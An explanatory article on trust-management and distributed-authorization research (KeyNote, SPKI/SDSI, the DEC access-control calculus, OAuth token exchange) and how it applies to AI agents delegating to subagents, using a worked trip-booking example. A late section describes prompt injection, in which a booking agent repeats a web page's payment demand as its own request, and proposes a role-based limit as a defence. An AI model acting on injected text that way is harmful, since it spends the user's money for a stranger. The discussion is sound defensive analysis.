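# What trust management and distributed authorization research offers AI agents that delegate to other agents

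## What happens when one AI agent delegates to another?

Trust management is a branch of computer security that studies how a computer on a network can decide whether a request, which may come from a party it has never dealt with, was authorized by someone entitled to do so. Trust management and the wider study of distributed authorization, which goes back to the late 1980s, have produced languages for delegating limited authority, methods for proving that it was delegated, and ways of revoking it. Researchers developed most of this with people, companies and conventional programs in mind. AI agents now delegate authority to one another too, and how much of the older work holds for them is an open question.

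### Agents, subagents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Tools are ordinary functions, such as a database query, a file operation or a payment. The model cannot run them itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains how a tool call works: the host software shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model outputs a structured call, and the host executes it and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, so they are the obvious place to check permission.

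An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and gives parts of it to other agents, called subagents. It can start a subagent through a tool call. In Claude Code, a programming agent, the model decides when to start subagents and how many, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. Subagents can start their own subagents, so one prompt "can grow into a tree of agents". By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main agent and twenty subagents at a time, and sets no limit on spending.

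Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up work. So an orchestrator gives a subagent two different things: a description of the task and the power to carry it out.

Claude Code sets a subagent's instructions and its tools separately. Unless the subagent starts from a copy of the conversation, the only content the parent passes to it is a plain-language prompt. The tools it may use are listed in another setting. A code reviewer with only three tools, for reading and searching files, cannot edit anything, whatever its prompt contains. If the developer omits the list, the subagent by default receives every tool available to subagents. Anthropic makes the same distinction when discussing how to stop a model from delegating too much. An instruction in the prompt "only steers Claude",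 whereas the software enforces its numerical limits however the model decides to delegate.

An instruction only steers an agent, partly because a language model receives everything as text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an argument that these models treat tool definitions and user instructions as indistinguishable tokens, although the two have very different consequences for security. A web page also arrives as text, which makes prompt injection possible, where an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction.

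Within one host program, a tool list may be enough, because the host knows which agent started which. When an agent belongs to another company and has a different host, protocols such as MCP (for reaching tools) and A2A (for messages between agents) can connect the two, but the receiving side still needs evidence that the authority is real. A credential provides that evidence through a signed or otherwise unforgeable statement that someone has a certain attribute or permission. Usually, the issuer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it.

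A credential covers much less than an instruction does. The instruction "Find somewhere quiet near the station and don't overspend" leaves a lot to the agent's judgement, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) identifies this vagueness as a source of agents' wide discretion. The credential "This key may spend $1,200 until 17:00" is exact, but it doesn't cover noise or distance from the station. This narrowness is partly deliberate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) holds that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do, and easier to constrain the resources it can reach.

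### Alice's trip

Suppose Alice asks a planning agent, P, to arrange a trip. She lets P read her calendar and spend up to $1,500 until 18:00. P, an orchestrator, starts a searcher, S, with read-only access, and a booker, B, which may spend $1,200 until 17:00. (Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a real agent like S, Claude Code's Explore subagent, which can search files but not change them.) B then hires an outside hotel agent, H, lets it spend $700, and writes 20:00 as the expiry. A payment agent, C, holds authority from P and also from E, a separate workflow that handles Alice's expenses.

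| Delegator | Delegate | Authority | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | P, planner | spend up to $1,500; read calendar | 18:00 |
| P | S, searcher | read-only access | none stated |
| P | B, booker | spend up to $1,200 | 17:00 |
| B | H, outside hotel agent | spend up to $700 | 20:00 |
| P | C, payment agent | make payments | none stated |
| E, Alice's expense workflow | C, payment agent | make payments | none stated |

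A principal is anything that can make a request or a statement: Alice, a company, a program, a cryptographic key, or an agent such as H. (In economists' principal-agent problem, the principal is only the party that delegates, and the worry is that the delegate has other motives.) Delegation is one principal giving another the right to act with some of its authority. The verifier is the program guarding a resource, here the payment service that holds Alice's money. It accepts Alice's authority over her own account without further proof, so Alice is the root. The credentials leading from her through P and B to H form a credential chain. Attenuation is passing on less authority than one holds, as P does when it gives B $1,200 out of $1,500. Revocation is withdrawing authority before it would have expired.

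The credential B issued to H is faulty because it expires at 20:00, while B's own authority ends at 17:00. C raises a different problem because it would still have a grant from E if Alice revoked the one she gave P.

### The question posed in 1996

H now requests $650 from the payment service. Conventionally, the service first establishes who sent the request, then checks an access control list, a table of which users may do what to which resources.

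*Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) argues that identifying a key's holder is the wrong place to begin, because an application needs to settle "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" The certificates of the time tied a public key to a name, so they could settle only "who is the holder of this public key?" A program using them had to check the signatures, check that nobody had revoked the certificates, find a path from a certifier it trusted, and extract the name. It then had to look up what the name was allowed to do and judge whether local policy allowed the request, and the certificates didn't help with either step. Every application had to build this last part for itself, and a mistake in matching names to permissions can be as dangerous as a mistake in matching keys to names.

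The trust management problem is the question of whether a given set of credentials proves that a request complies with the local security policy. This standard wording comes from *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security*, a 1999 paper by Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, which credits the idea to the earlier paper that named the problem. A program that answers the question takes the request, the credentials and the policy as input, and does not need anybody's name.

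The 1999 paper also gives the best reason for the change. On a large network, the parties who may make requests and the requests they may make change constantly, so nobody can list them beforehand. Even knowing reliably who signed a request is of little use if the verifier has never heard of the signer. In H's case, the payment service could know for certain which hotel company runs H and still have no idea whether Alice agreed to anything. Ioannidis and Keromytis (2004), in *Distributed Trust*, add that N users and M protected objects require N × M rules, each of which grows with the number of conditions. Where orchestrators start subagents for a few minutes' work, N would change too quickly for anyone to write those rules.

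Identity still matters after the decision, when somebody has to answer for the result. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation in an example much like Alice's trip. Ownership ties an agent to the person responsible for it, while a delegation lets the agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and then expires.

### PolicyMaker and KeyNote

The 1996 paper came with a prototype, PolicyMaker. Each PolicyMaker assertion contains a source, one or more keys, and a filter, which is a small program that accepts or rejects descriptions of actions. The assertion means that the source trusts those keys for any action the filter accepts. Assertions from the verifier's own policy need no signature, while all others are signed credentials. To decide a request, PolicyMaker looks for a chain of assertions from the policy to the requesting key in which every filter accepts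 the action. A company could let a key sign purchase orders up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 with a second authorized key, without recording whose keys they were.

Allowing filters to be arbitrary programs made the general checking problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Ioannidis and Keromytis recount that later work proved this, and also proved the problem NP-hard (in practice, no fast method is known) even in some natural special cases. PolicyMaker therefore implemented a restricted version that can be solved in reasonable time. Its correctness depends on assertions being monotonic, meaning that adding a credential can never turn an approval into a refusal.

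KeyNote, which Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, specified, gave up some of this generality. It has a single assertion language without loops, so the cost of running an assertion stays in proportion to its length, and it verifies signatures itself, a job that PolicyMaker left to the application. A KeyNote principal may be a physical entity, a process, a public key "or any other convenient abstraction", and an AI agent therefore qualifies without any change to the definition. With labels in place of real keys, P's grant to B would look roughly like this:

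```
Authorizer: P's key
Licensees:  B's key
Conditions: (app_domain == "SPEND") && (@dollars <= 1200) && (@time < 1700);
Signature:  P's signature
```

KeyNote starts from the local policy and searches for a path to the key that made the request, using only assertions whose conditions hold. At 16:30, H's request for $650 succeeds because it falls within the limits Alice set for P, P set for B, and B set for H. At 17:30, the same request fails because P's condition for B no longer holds, even though H's own credential says 20:00. An assertion in the middle of a chain can only pass on or narrow the authority that earlier ones granted, so the check gives the right result even if nobody notices B's error. H may still be harmed if it relied on the later time and held a room.

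Two limits on this result matter for agents. First, a KeyNote condition applies to one request at a time, so H could ask for $700 twice and succeed both times unless the payment service keeps a running total and includes it in the description of the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar failure across agents: an orchestrator with permission to buy one item gives two purchasing agents permission to buy one each, and they buy two. Second, KeyNote only returns a verdict on the action the application describes. Nothing in KeyNote prevents the application from describing the action falsely or ignoring the verdict.

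### Two senses of "not deterministic"

It is tempting to conclude that such systems cannot govern AI agents because agents are not deterministic. That phrase runs together two properties.

An agent may act differently on the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent might start different subagents today and tomorrow for an identical request. Conventional programs can vary too, through timing or deliberate randomness. Variation causes the most trouble when an action has to be repeated. Services commonly avoid charging a customer twice by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring duplicates. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching to another tool, and then the service cannot recognise the repeat.

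The other property is that nobody can specify the agent's behaviour in advance, even if its outputs are perfectly repeatable. Zhou and Zhang write that in a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which. An agent works this out while running, from text that mixes instructions with outside material, and its plan is often incomplete when somebody grants it authority. When Alice gives P $1,500, neither she nor P's developer knows that B will hire H, and neither could find out by reading P's code.

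But much the same is true of people, and trust management was developed largely with people in mind. The examples in the 1996 paper concern bank officers approving loans and company directors signing purchase orders. In the KeyNote specification, a chief financial officer who may approve spending below $10,000 lets the vice president and any one of five middle managers jointly approve sums below $7,500, with a log entry for sums of $2,500 or more. Two managers cannot approve $5,500 without the vice president. The company can set these limits without predicting what any of them will want to buy. The 1999 paper also mentions programs, listing "Mobile Agents" among the developments straining older security mechanisms.

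These methods can still apply to agents that behave unpredictably, but whether a given result carries over depends on what it assumed about the delegate. The duplicate check assumes a fixed program that repeats a request in the same form. A rule that ties permission to a key assumes that the delegate protects its key, because the verifier can check the signature but not who produced it. The log entry in the KeyNote example does not block any action, and it deters a manager only if the manager expects someone to read the log and fears the consequences. A subagent that ceases to exist when its task ends probably has nothing comparable to fear. Countersignatures assume that the two signers judge independently, but two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake about the same page. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among delegates makes failures more correlated.

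The payment service refuses H at 17:30 whether H is honest, mistaken or hostile, as long as the service has the right time, runs the KeyNote check before it pays and follows the result.

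## Who is speaking when an agent acts for someone?

When B asks the payment service to pay a hotel $650, B makes the request, but the money is Alice's and the job came from P. The service could treat the request as Alice's own, as B's, or as one that B makes on Alice's behalf, and it might reasonably decide each case differently. Around 1990, researchers at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation developed a logic that gives these descriptions exact meanings. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out its mathematics, and *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a working system that the researchers built on it.

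### Says, speaks for and controls

"A says s" means that a principal A asserts a statement s. The statement may be a fact, such as who a key belongs to, or a request. Lampson and colleagues give a request a truth value by reading "read file foo" as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". A may be absent and may never have seen s, since the formula means only that the verifier "can proceed as though A has uttered s". Alice will "say" most of what her agents request in this sense.

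"A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too. This makes A at least as powerful as B, whereas people usually think of a spokesman as the less powerful party. The relation is transitive, so if B speaks for P and P speaks for Alice, then B speaks for Alice. It also connects people and programs to the channels they use, such as cryptographic keys and network connections. Only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly, so the payment service attributes a message signed with B's key to B on the basis that the key speaks for B.

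"A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds. In other words, the verifier trusts A on s. An access control list for a payment is then a list of the principals that control it.

The hand-off rule permits delegation: if A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. Lampson and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that, without it, B could get the same effect by asking A to make each statement directly, as long as A is competent and reachable. If Alice hands off to P, and P hands off to B, the payment service can reason as follows.

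```
1. Alice controls "pay $650"          the service's access list
2. Alice says (P speaks for Alice)    Alice's credential
3. P says (B speaks for P)            P's credential
4. B says "pay $650"                  the request
5. P speaks for Alice                 from 2, by hand-off
6. B speaks for P                     from 3, by hand-off
7. P says "pay $650"                  from 4 and 6
8. Alice says "pay $650"              from 5 and 7
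9. "pay $650"                         from 1 and 8
```

The service pays, but none of the credentials specifies an amount. If Alice controls larger payments, B could obtain $15,000 in the same way, although P meant to allow it only $1,200. The derivation also loses track of P and B, so by line 8 the request is attributed to Alice alone. Lampson and colleagues advise handing off authority only to a recipient you trust with it as much as you trust yourself, and few people would trust a booking agent that much.

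Hand-off also goes wrong for groups, because in this logic every member of a group speaks for it. Suppose Alice put P, S and B in a group called TravelAgents. S, the searcher with read-only access, could announce that H speaks for TravelAgents. Its statement would count as the group's, so hand-off would make H a member. For this reason, Abadi and colleagues accept hand-off only case by case, not as a general axiom. Lampson and colleagues adopt the general axiom for simplicity but concede in a footnote that it is too powerful.

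### Quoting someone and acting for someone

The calculus keeps intermediaries visible by building compound principals out of simple ones. "B quoting A" is a principal that says s whenever B says that A says s. B may be mistaken or lying, so this doesn't establish that A said s. If P sends the payment service a signed message that Alice wants a room, the service has only P's word for it. The service could still put "P quoting Alice" on its access list, but P could then spend Alice's money without her ever having appointed P.

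"P for Alice" means that Alice has appointed agent P to act for her, which P cannot show just by quoting her. In the 1992 system, Alice makes the appointment by stating that P, when quoting her, speaks for "P for Alice". P accepts by making the same statement while quoting her. After that, when P quotes Alice in a request, the service attributes the request to "P for Alice". If P doesn't quote her, the service attributes the request to P alone.

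P has to accept the delegation because a verifier may trust "P for Alice" with something it would not let Alice do herself. P therefore adds its own authority to her requests, and Lampson and colleagues don't want any program to do that by accident.

The 1993 paper defines "for" using an imaginary delegation server. Alice tells the server that she has delegated to P, and the server then backs whatever P says in her name. "P for Alice" means P and the server together, both quoting Alice. Nobody needs to build the server, and Abadi and colleagues remark that it may be better not to, because a real server could be attacked.

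Compound principals let a verifier treat Alice and her delegates differently. The payment service might let Alice pay up to $5,000 but let "P for Alice" pay only $1,000. P's request for $1,200 would then fail, even though Alice allowed P $1,500. The limit protects the service only if the service also refuses a complete hand-off from Alice to P, which would let P appear as Alice herself. Compound principals also help C, which holds authority from both P and Alice's expense workflow, E. "C for P" and "C for E" are different principals, so C has to state which authority it is using.

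Abadi and colleagues show that a machine acting for a user may have fewer or more rights than the user. A file server may refuse to show a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even if the user has logged on there. It may also let a machine read a program that the user may run but not read, if the machine is trusted not to show it to the user. In an example from Lampson and colleagues, an entry in a file's access list names a machine from a certain group running the accounting program for a particular user. That entry doesn't let the user read the file with any other program.

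Because the verifiers' lists set these permissions, the strength of a delegation depends on the verifier. Abadi and colleagues conclude that a delegation's meaning is "a matter of policy or convention". Alice has to be more careful in delegating to P where services treat an agent as its user than where they give agents few permissions.

### Longer chains

Karen Sollins had already raised the problem of longer delegation chains in *Cascaded Authentication* (1988). When one service calls a second, which calls a third, the third has to judge a request from someone it has never dealt with, and the intermediaries may not all deserve the same trust. Abadi and colleagues cite her work among the few designs at the time that let a decision depend on the delegate as well as the delegator.

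In their calculus, H's request comes from "H for (B for (P for Alice))". The brackets affect the meaning. In a shorter chain where B works directly for Alice, "H for (B for Alice)" implies "(H for B) for Alice", but the reverse does not hold. In the second form, H may have dealt only with B and never checked that B was Alice's delegate, or even that Alice exists. A hotel agent that takes a booking agent's word about its customer is in this position.

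Deciding whether a compound principal satisfies an access list takes exponential time in general, and Abadi and colleagues feared that their algorithms would be too slow in practice even on small expressions. They therefore proposed a simpler check, which ignores the brackets and compares the requester with each entry on the list, place by place. The requester and the entry must have the same number of places. An entry for "approved agent for approved agent for Alice" admits B, acting for P, but not H, which is one step further from Alice.

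This is awkward for agents, because an orchestrator decides at runtime how many layers of delegates to use. The 1993 paper has a notation for one or more repetitions, so the payment service could write a single entry for "one or more approved agents, for Alice", though it would still have to decide which agents to approve.

### Speaking for someone about some things

Compound principals show who is involved, but they don't solve the problem of the $15,000. The DEC researchers proposed using roles, which are weaker versions of a principal. Alice could adopt the role "Alice as traveller" and delegate only that role to P. But each service would then have to add "Alice as traveller" to its access lists with suitable permissions, and Alice may have no right to edit those lists.

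*A Formal Semantics for SPKI* (Howell and Kotz, 2000) removed this obstacle by putting the limit into the delegation. "B speaks for A regarding T", where T is a set of statements, means that if B says something in T, A says it too. It gives B no power to speak for A on anything outside T. Alice can let P speak for her regarding payments of up to $1,500 without asking any service to change its list. SecPAL, a later policy language, builds this kind of limited delegation into its rules with "can say".

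Howell and Kotz prove that a chain of restricted delegations yields a delegation over the intersection of the sets. They treat time in the same way, by supposing that each statement describes when an action is to happen as well as what it is. H's authority then works out like this:

| Delegation | Set of payments |
|---|---|
| P speaks for Alice | up to $1,500, before 18:00 |
| B speaks for P | up to $1,200, before 17:00 |
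| H speaks for B | up to $700, before 20:00 |
| H speaks for Alice | up to $700, before 17:00 |

This matches the KeyNote verdict on H, but here the result follows from what delegation means rather than from how a particular checker works. After 17:00 the delegation is still logically valid, but it is of no use to H.

Separate delegations do not always combine as expected. If Alice lets B speak for her regarding flights, and separately regarding hotels, B does not necessarily speak for her regarding both together. A single delegation over both would also commit her to any statement B makes that links the two, such as "if the flight is booked, book the hotel", and neither of her delegations covers such statements.

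Limits on a delegation also complicate quoting. Suppose P speaks for Alice regarding payments. When P passes on what B said, "P quoting B" does not automatically speak for "Alice quoting B" regarding payments. Howell and Kotz can restore the inference, but only if Alice's delegation explicitly includes the quotations on which she is willing to believe P. They regard this requirement as awkward but necessary, because an automatic inference would let malicious principals in effect extend a delegation limited to payments to cover everything. The 1993 calculus builds "for" out of quoting, so a designer who wants to limit what an agent may do and also record whom it acts for cannot simply combine the two mechanisms.

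### Subject and actor in OAuth

Many web services use OAuth, a framework in which an authorization server issues an access token and a program presents it to the service holding the user's data. If P uses Alice's own token, its requests identify only Alice to the payment service. In the terms of the calculus, P speaks for Alice without restriction on everything the token covers.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (the internet standard RFC 8693). The service cannot distinguish P from Alice within the rights the token confers. Giving the token a narrow scope or a short lifetime limits the damage and makes the arrangement resemble Howell and Kotz's restricted form, but the service still cannot tell that P is the one acting.

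The standard uses the word "delegation" only when P keeps its own identity. The token then lists Alice as the subject and P as the actor. To get such a token, P sends the authorization server one token representing Alice and another representing itself. The second is optional, but if the developer leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when P sends both, the server may omit the actor from the token it issues.

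A token can also record a chain, by nesting one actor inside another. H's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "Alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "H",
    "act": {
      "sub": "B",
      "act": { "sub": "P" }
    }
  }
}
```

This looks like "H for (B for (P for Alice))", but Jones and colleagues require the service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here H, when it makes access control decisions. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service may therefore give H, acting for Alice, less access than it gives Alice, but it must not use distrust of B as a reason to refuse H, even though B's name is in the token.

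The rule applies to the service that receives the token, so an authorization server could still examine the chain before issuing a token. The standard also lets a token name a party that may become the actor. Alice could use this to authorize P, which she chose herself, but she could hardly name H, which B found later.

The calculus and the exchanged token also differ in the evidence they provide. In the calculus, each step rests on a statement by the delegator, which the verifier can trace to the delegator's key. In an exchanged token, the authorization server writes the history, so the server's record is the service's only evidence that B and P took part. That is probably good enough inside one company. When H belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the payment service may have little reason to trust that server's record of B.

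Engineers are now trying to fill these gaps with agents in mind, including in two Internet-Drafts, which are working proposals rather than standards. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write that the token exchange standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses, among other things. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) writes that different types of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent an actor or classify what kind of entity it is.

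### What the logic takes as given

Every derivation in the calculus begins with a statement made on a channel. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has to assume this first step because it cannot establish it. For a key, the assumption is usually sound. If only B's host program holds the secret key, a valid signature shows that the message came from that program.

They also wanted verifiers to know which program was speaking. A machine can compute a digest of a program, a short fingerprint of its exact text, and then make statements in the role of that program. They define a program as "something that obeys a specification", so someone who recognises the accounting program's digest knows roughly what requests to expect from it. A digest of B's host software and model would identify B just as exactly, but nobody has a specification of which payments the model will request.

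B's requests also depend on everything the model has read. The $650 payment may originate in P's instructions, a hotel's web page or a message from H, and B's signature looks the same in each case. A conventional program that relays a customer's message can mark it as a quotation, because the programmer knows which part of memory holds the message. A language model receives everything as text and may repeat a web page's demand as its own. The payment service then receives the demand as "B says", when it should have received it as "B quoting the page", a principal that nobody trusts with money. The injected text acts as if it spoke for B, although B never handed off any authority to it.

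People are also swayed by what they read, and the logic was never meant to detect that. A manager fooled by a fraudulent invoice has still said "pay". By the same standard, B has said "pay", and the steps from that statement to Alice remain valid. The weak point is Alice's decision to delegate, because she relies on B to keep her wishes separate from any stranger's text it reads, and language models do not do this reliably.

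Roles partly solve this problem. In one of Lampson and colleagues' schemes for controlling viruses, a machine assigns the role "unknown" to any program without a certificate, and that program can reach only what access lists explicitly open to the role. Similarly, once B's host had shown the model an outside page, it could send all of B's later requests as "B as exposed", and the payment service could set a lower limit for that principal. The host can do this without analyzing the page or the model. Abadi and colleagues specify that a principal acting in a role cannot recover its full powers on its own, so the model could not regain the higher limit as long as the host kept the key. However, a booking agent has to read hotels' pages to do its job, so B would be under the lower limit most of the time.

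## How does a chain of certificates prove permission?

When a service receives an exchanged OAuth token, its only evidence of the earlier delegations is a history that the authorization server wrote. In SPKI/SDSI, a system from the late 1990s, every delegator signs its own grant, and the service combines the grants with a single rule. Two groups merged their designs in 1997 to create the system. Butler Lampson and Ronald Rivest had designed SDSI (Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure), whose main novelty was how it named people and programs. Carl Ellison and others had designed SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), which concentrated on granting permissions. According to *Certificate chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (Clarke, Elien and colleagues, 2001), both groups found X.509, the established certificate standard, too complex and not flexible enough.

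### Keys and local names

In SPKI/SDSI, a principal is a public key, no matter who or what holds it. A grant normally gives permission directly to a key, as in "this key may spend up to $700".

In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) explain why granting permission to a key is safer than granting it to a name. If one certificate gives a permission to a name and another ties the name to a key, an attacker who subverts either issuer can obtain the permission. If the permission goes directly to the key, only that grant needs strong protection. After something goes wrong, investigators may still want to know who holds H's key, but an error in their records would not let anyone spend Alice's money.

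Names remain useful because people cannot remember keys and because keys change. In SPKI/SDSI, each key has its own name space, in which its holder can define any names it likes, and there are no global names. "P's searcher" consists of P's key and the word "searcher", and only P can define it, by signing a name certificate. Another planner's "searcher" is a separate name.

Names can also be linked. If Alice defines "planner" as P's key and P defines "searcher" as S's key, then "Alice's planner's searcher" refers to S's key. Alice can use this name without knowing S's key. If P changes its key, Alice only has to update her definition of "planner", but P must sign its own definitions again with the new key.

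A name stands for a set of keys, which may be empty. Each certificate for the name can add keys to the set, but no certificate can remove them. P can therefore create a group by signing several certificates for the same name. It can also grant a permission to "P's searcher" before any searcher exists, because the order in which P issues the certificates doesn't matter.

### Five fields and one rule

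To decide a request, the payment service first checks the signature on each grant and then reduces the grant to a tuple, a record with five fields:

- the issuer, the key that makes the grant;
- the subject, the key or name that receives it;
- the delegation flag, which is true if the subject may pass the permission on;
- the authorization, a description of the permitted actions;
- the validity dates, the times at which the grant starts and ends.

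Two tuples combine as follows:

```
(I1, S1, D1, A1, V1) + (I2, S2, D2, A2, V2)
      gives (I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)

if S1 = I2, D1 is true, and both intersections succeed
```

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two fields, or what they have in common. For dates, the intersection runs from the later start time to the earlier end time. If the two periods don't overlap, the combination fails.

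The chain for H begins with an unsigned entry in the payment service's own access list, whose issuer is the reserved word "Self".

| Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Authorization | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Alice | yes | any payment from her account | no limit |
| Alice | P | yes | payments up to $1,500 | 18:00 |
| P | B | yes | payments up to $1,200 | 17:00 |
| B | H | no | payments up to $700 | 20:00 |

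Combining the first two tuples produces a tuple in which Self grants P up to $1,500 until 18:00. Combining that tuple with P's grant and then B's gives H up to $700 until 17:00, the same result as in KeyNote and in Howell and Kotz's logic. If B had written $2,000 instead of $700, H would have received only $1,200, B's own limit.

Now suppose P had set the delegation flag in B's grant to false. B could still spend up to $1,200 itself, but its certificate for H would be worthless, because the rule requires a true flag in the first of the two tuples. The signature on H's certificate would still be genuine, so H can find out that it has no authority only by checking the whole chain. (SPKI's designers disagreed over whether a delegator should also be able to limit the number of further steps, and settled on a plain yes or no.)

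If P gives B a certificate that allows delegation, and later an otherwise identical one with the delegation flag set to false, B can still use the first to delegate. SPKI's specification doesn't discuss this case. In *A logical reconstruction of SPKI*, Halpern and van der Meyden treat the second certificate as leaving open whether B may delegate, not as forbidding it, so it doesn't override the first.

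Names are another way around the delegation flag. Suppose Alice grants a permission to "P's booker" and forbids delegation. The bookers cannot pass the permission on, but P can still give it to anyone by adding their key to the name. Granting a permission to a name therefore means trusting whoever defines the name, whatever the flag is set to.

The service's list can stay very short because it needs an entry for Alice but not for her agents. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a firewall protecting US military computers. A conventional access list would have to include everyone in the armed forces who might need to get through, and further lists would have to specify who could edit each part of it. With certificates, the firewall needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense, who delegates permission to subordinates, who delegate it to theirs. With such a short list, the firewall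 would need no disk and could fit in one hand.

### Finding the chain

In SPKI/SDSI, the requester normally finds the chain, and the service only checks it. The table above lists the right certificates in the right order, but a requester may hold hundreds, most of them irrelevant. The requester also has to resolve names, since P may have granted permission to "P's booker" and defined that name separately.

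Clarke built a web server that works this way, described in *SPKI/SDSI HTTP Server / Certificate Chain Discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (2001). When a browser requests a protected page, the server sends back the page's access list. The browser searches the user's certificates for a chain that starts from that list, then sends the chain with a signed request. If the chain and signature are valid, the server returns the page.

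If certificates use only simple names, the search for a chain is a search for a path through a graph in which certificates connect keys and names. Linked names can produce new names that were not in the graph at the start. For example, if Alice makes a grant to "Alice's planner's booker" and defines her planner as P, the grant goes to "P's booker", a name that may not appear in any of the original certificates.

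The algorithm from Clarke and colleagues gets rid of the names first and then looks for a path. For H's request to pay $650, it would run like this:

1. Discard certificates that are not currently valid, and grants that do not cover a payment of $650.
2. Wherever a certificate defines a name as a single key, put the key in place of the name in the other certificates. P's grant to "P's booker", together with P's definition of that name as B, yields a grant from P to B. Repeat until nothing new appears.
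3. Discard the name certificates and any grant whose subject is still a name. Also discard grants that forbid delegation, unless they go to H.
4. Treat each remaining grant as an arrow from one key to another, and search for a path from Self to H.
5. Work back to the signed certificates behind each arrow, and output them as the chain.

The second step allows only substitutions that make a name shorter, so it always ends. Without that restriction, a certificate defining "P's team" as "P's team's team" would make the program run forever. Clarke and colleagues prove that the restricted version still finds every key that belongs to the names in the certificates.

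The running time depends on n, the number of certificates, and l, the length of the longest subject. Each certificate the second step creates is one of the n originals with the front of its subject replaced by a key. There are at most about n possible keys and l places to cut the subject, so the step creates at most about n²l certificates. Each may combine with up to n name definitions, so the total work is at most proportional to n³l. If each conclusion follows from the certificates in only one way, as Clarke and colleagues expect in practice, the bound falls to n²l. For 1,000 certificates and a longest subject of length three, that is roughly three million steps instead of three billion, ignoring constant factors.

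No algorithm can solve PolicyMaker's general checking problem. SPKI/SDSI avoids this problem by not allowing arbitrary programs as conditions. Its certificates can only define names or grant permissions, and Clarke's thesis credits the strict separation of the two for making the new algorithm faster than its predecessor by a factor of n.

### Certificates kept in different places

Clarke and colleagues assume that the requester already has the certificates it needs, and leave the problem of collecting them to future research. H would have this problem if B sent it only the last certificate in the chain. B, P or Alice might hold the others, and H may never have heard of P.

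A program can search for the chain from either end, by asking each issuer what it has granted or each recipient what it has received. Both searches fail if, for example, only P keeps the certificate it received from Alice and the one it issued to B. Neither search reaches P, because Alice has no record of what she granted and B has no record of what it received.

Ninghui Li, William Winsborough and John Mitchell developed a way to prevent such gaps. Their algorithm starts from the request and fetches only certificates that might be relevant, searching from one end of the chain or both. Each kind of name also has a storage rule that determines whether issuers or recipients must keep its certificates. If everyone follows compatible rules, the search will find a chain whenever one exists. They developed the method for RT0, a language that Li and Mitchell describe in *Understanding SPKI/SDSI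 Using First-Order Logic* as SDSI plus the ability to intersect groups.

A simpler method is for each certificate to link to the ones that support it. Cao, Thummala and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Linking and Caching for Logical Trust*, identify gathering the relevant certificates as a key barrier to using systems of this kind, and they built SAFE to try to remove it. In SAFE, issuers put certificates in a shared store. Each certificate's address is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the issuer's key and a label the issuer chose, and a certificate can contain the addresses of others. B's certificate for H would link to P's certificate for B, which would link to Alice's for P. H would then send the payment service one address, and the service would follow the links and keep copies of the certificates for next time.

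In an earlier paper on the system, *SAFE* (Thummala and Chase, 2015), the store must be reliably available, but nobody has to trust it, because each certificate carries its issuer's signature. A dishonest store could make a valid request fail by withholding a certificate, but it could not forge a grant.

### What the reduction rule misses

Li and Mitchell prove that SPKI's rule for combining tuples is sound but incomplete. Every tuple the rule produces follows from the certificates, but some tuples that follow can't be produced this way. Suppose P gives S one certificate to read and write a folder and another to delete files in it. S may therefore read and delete, but the rule cannot produce a single tuple that grants both permissions, because it keeps only what two authorizations have in common.

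This does no harm for most requests. Halpern and van der Meyden show that SPKI's rules, including those for replacing names with keys, are enough for any conclusion about one key, one action and one moment, such as whether H may pay $650 at 16:30 or whether S may delete a particular file now.

The gap matters when someone wants a broader conclusion. SPKI lets a verifier summarize a chain in one new certificate, which could save later verifiers from rechecking a long line of subagents. But if B had one grant for the morning and an identical one for the afternoon, SPKI's rules could not merge them into a single grant for the day. Halpern and van der Meyden add rules for joining periods and sets of actions, among other things, and prove that the larger set of rules is complete if there are enough possible keys, as there are in practice.

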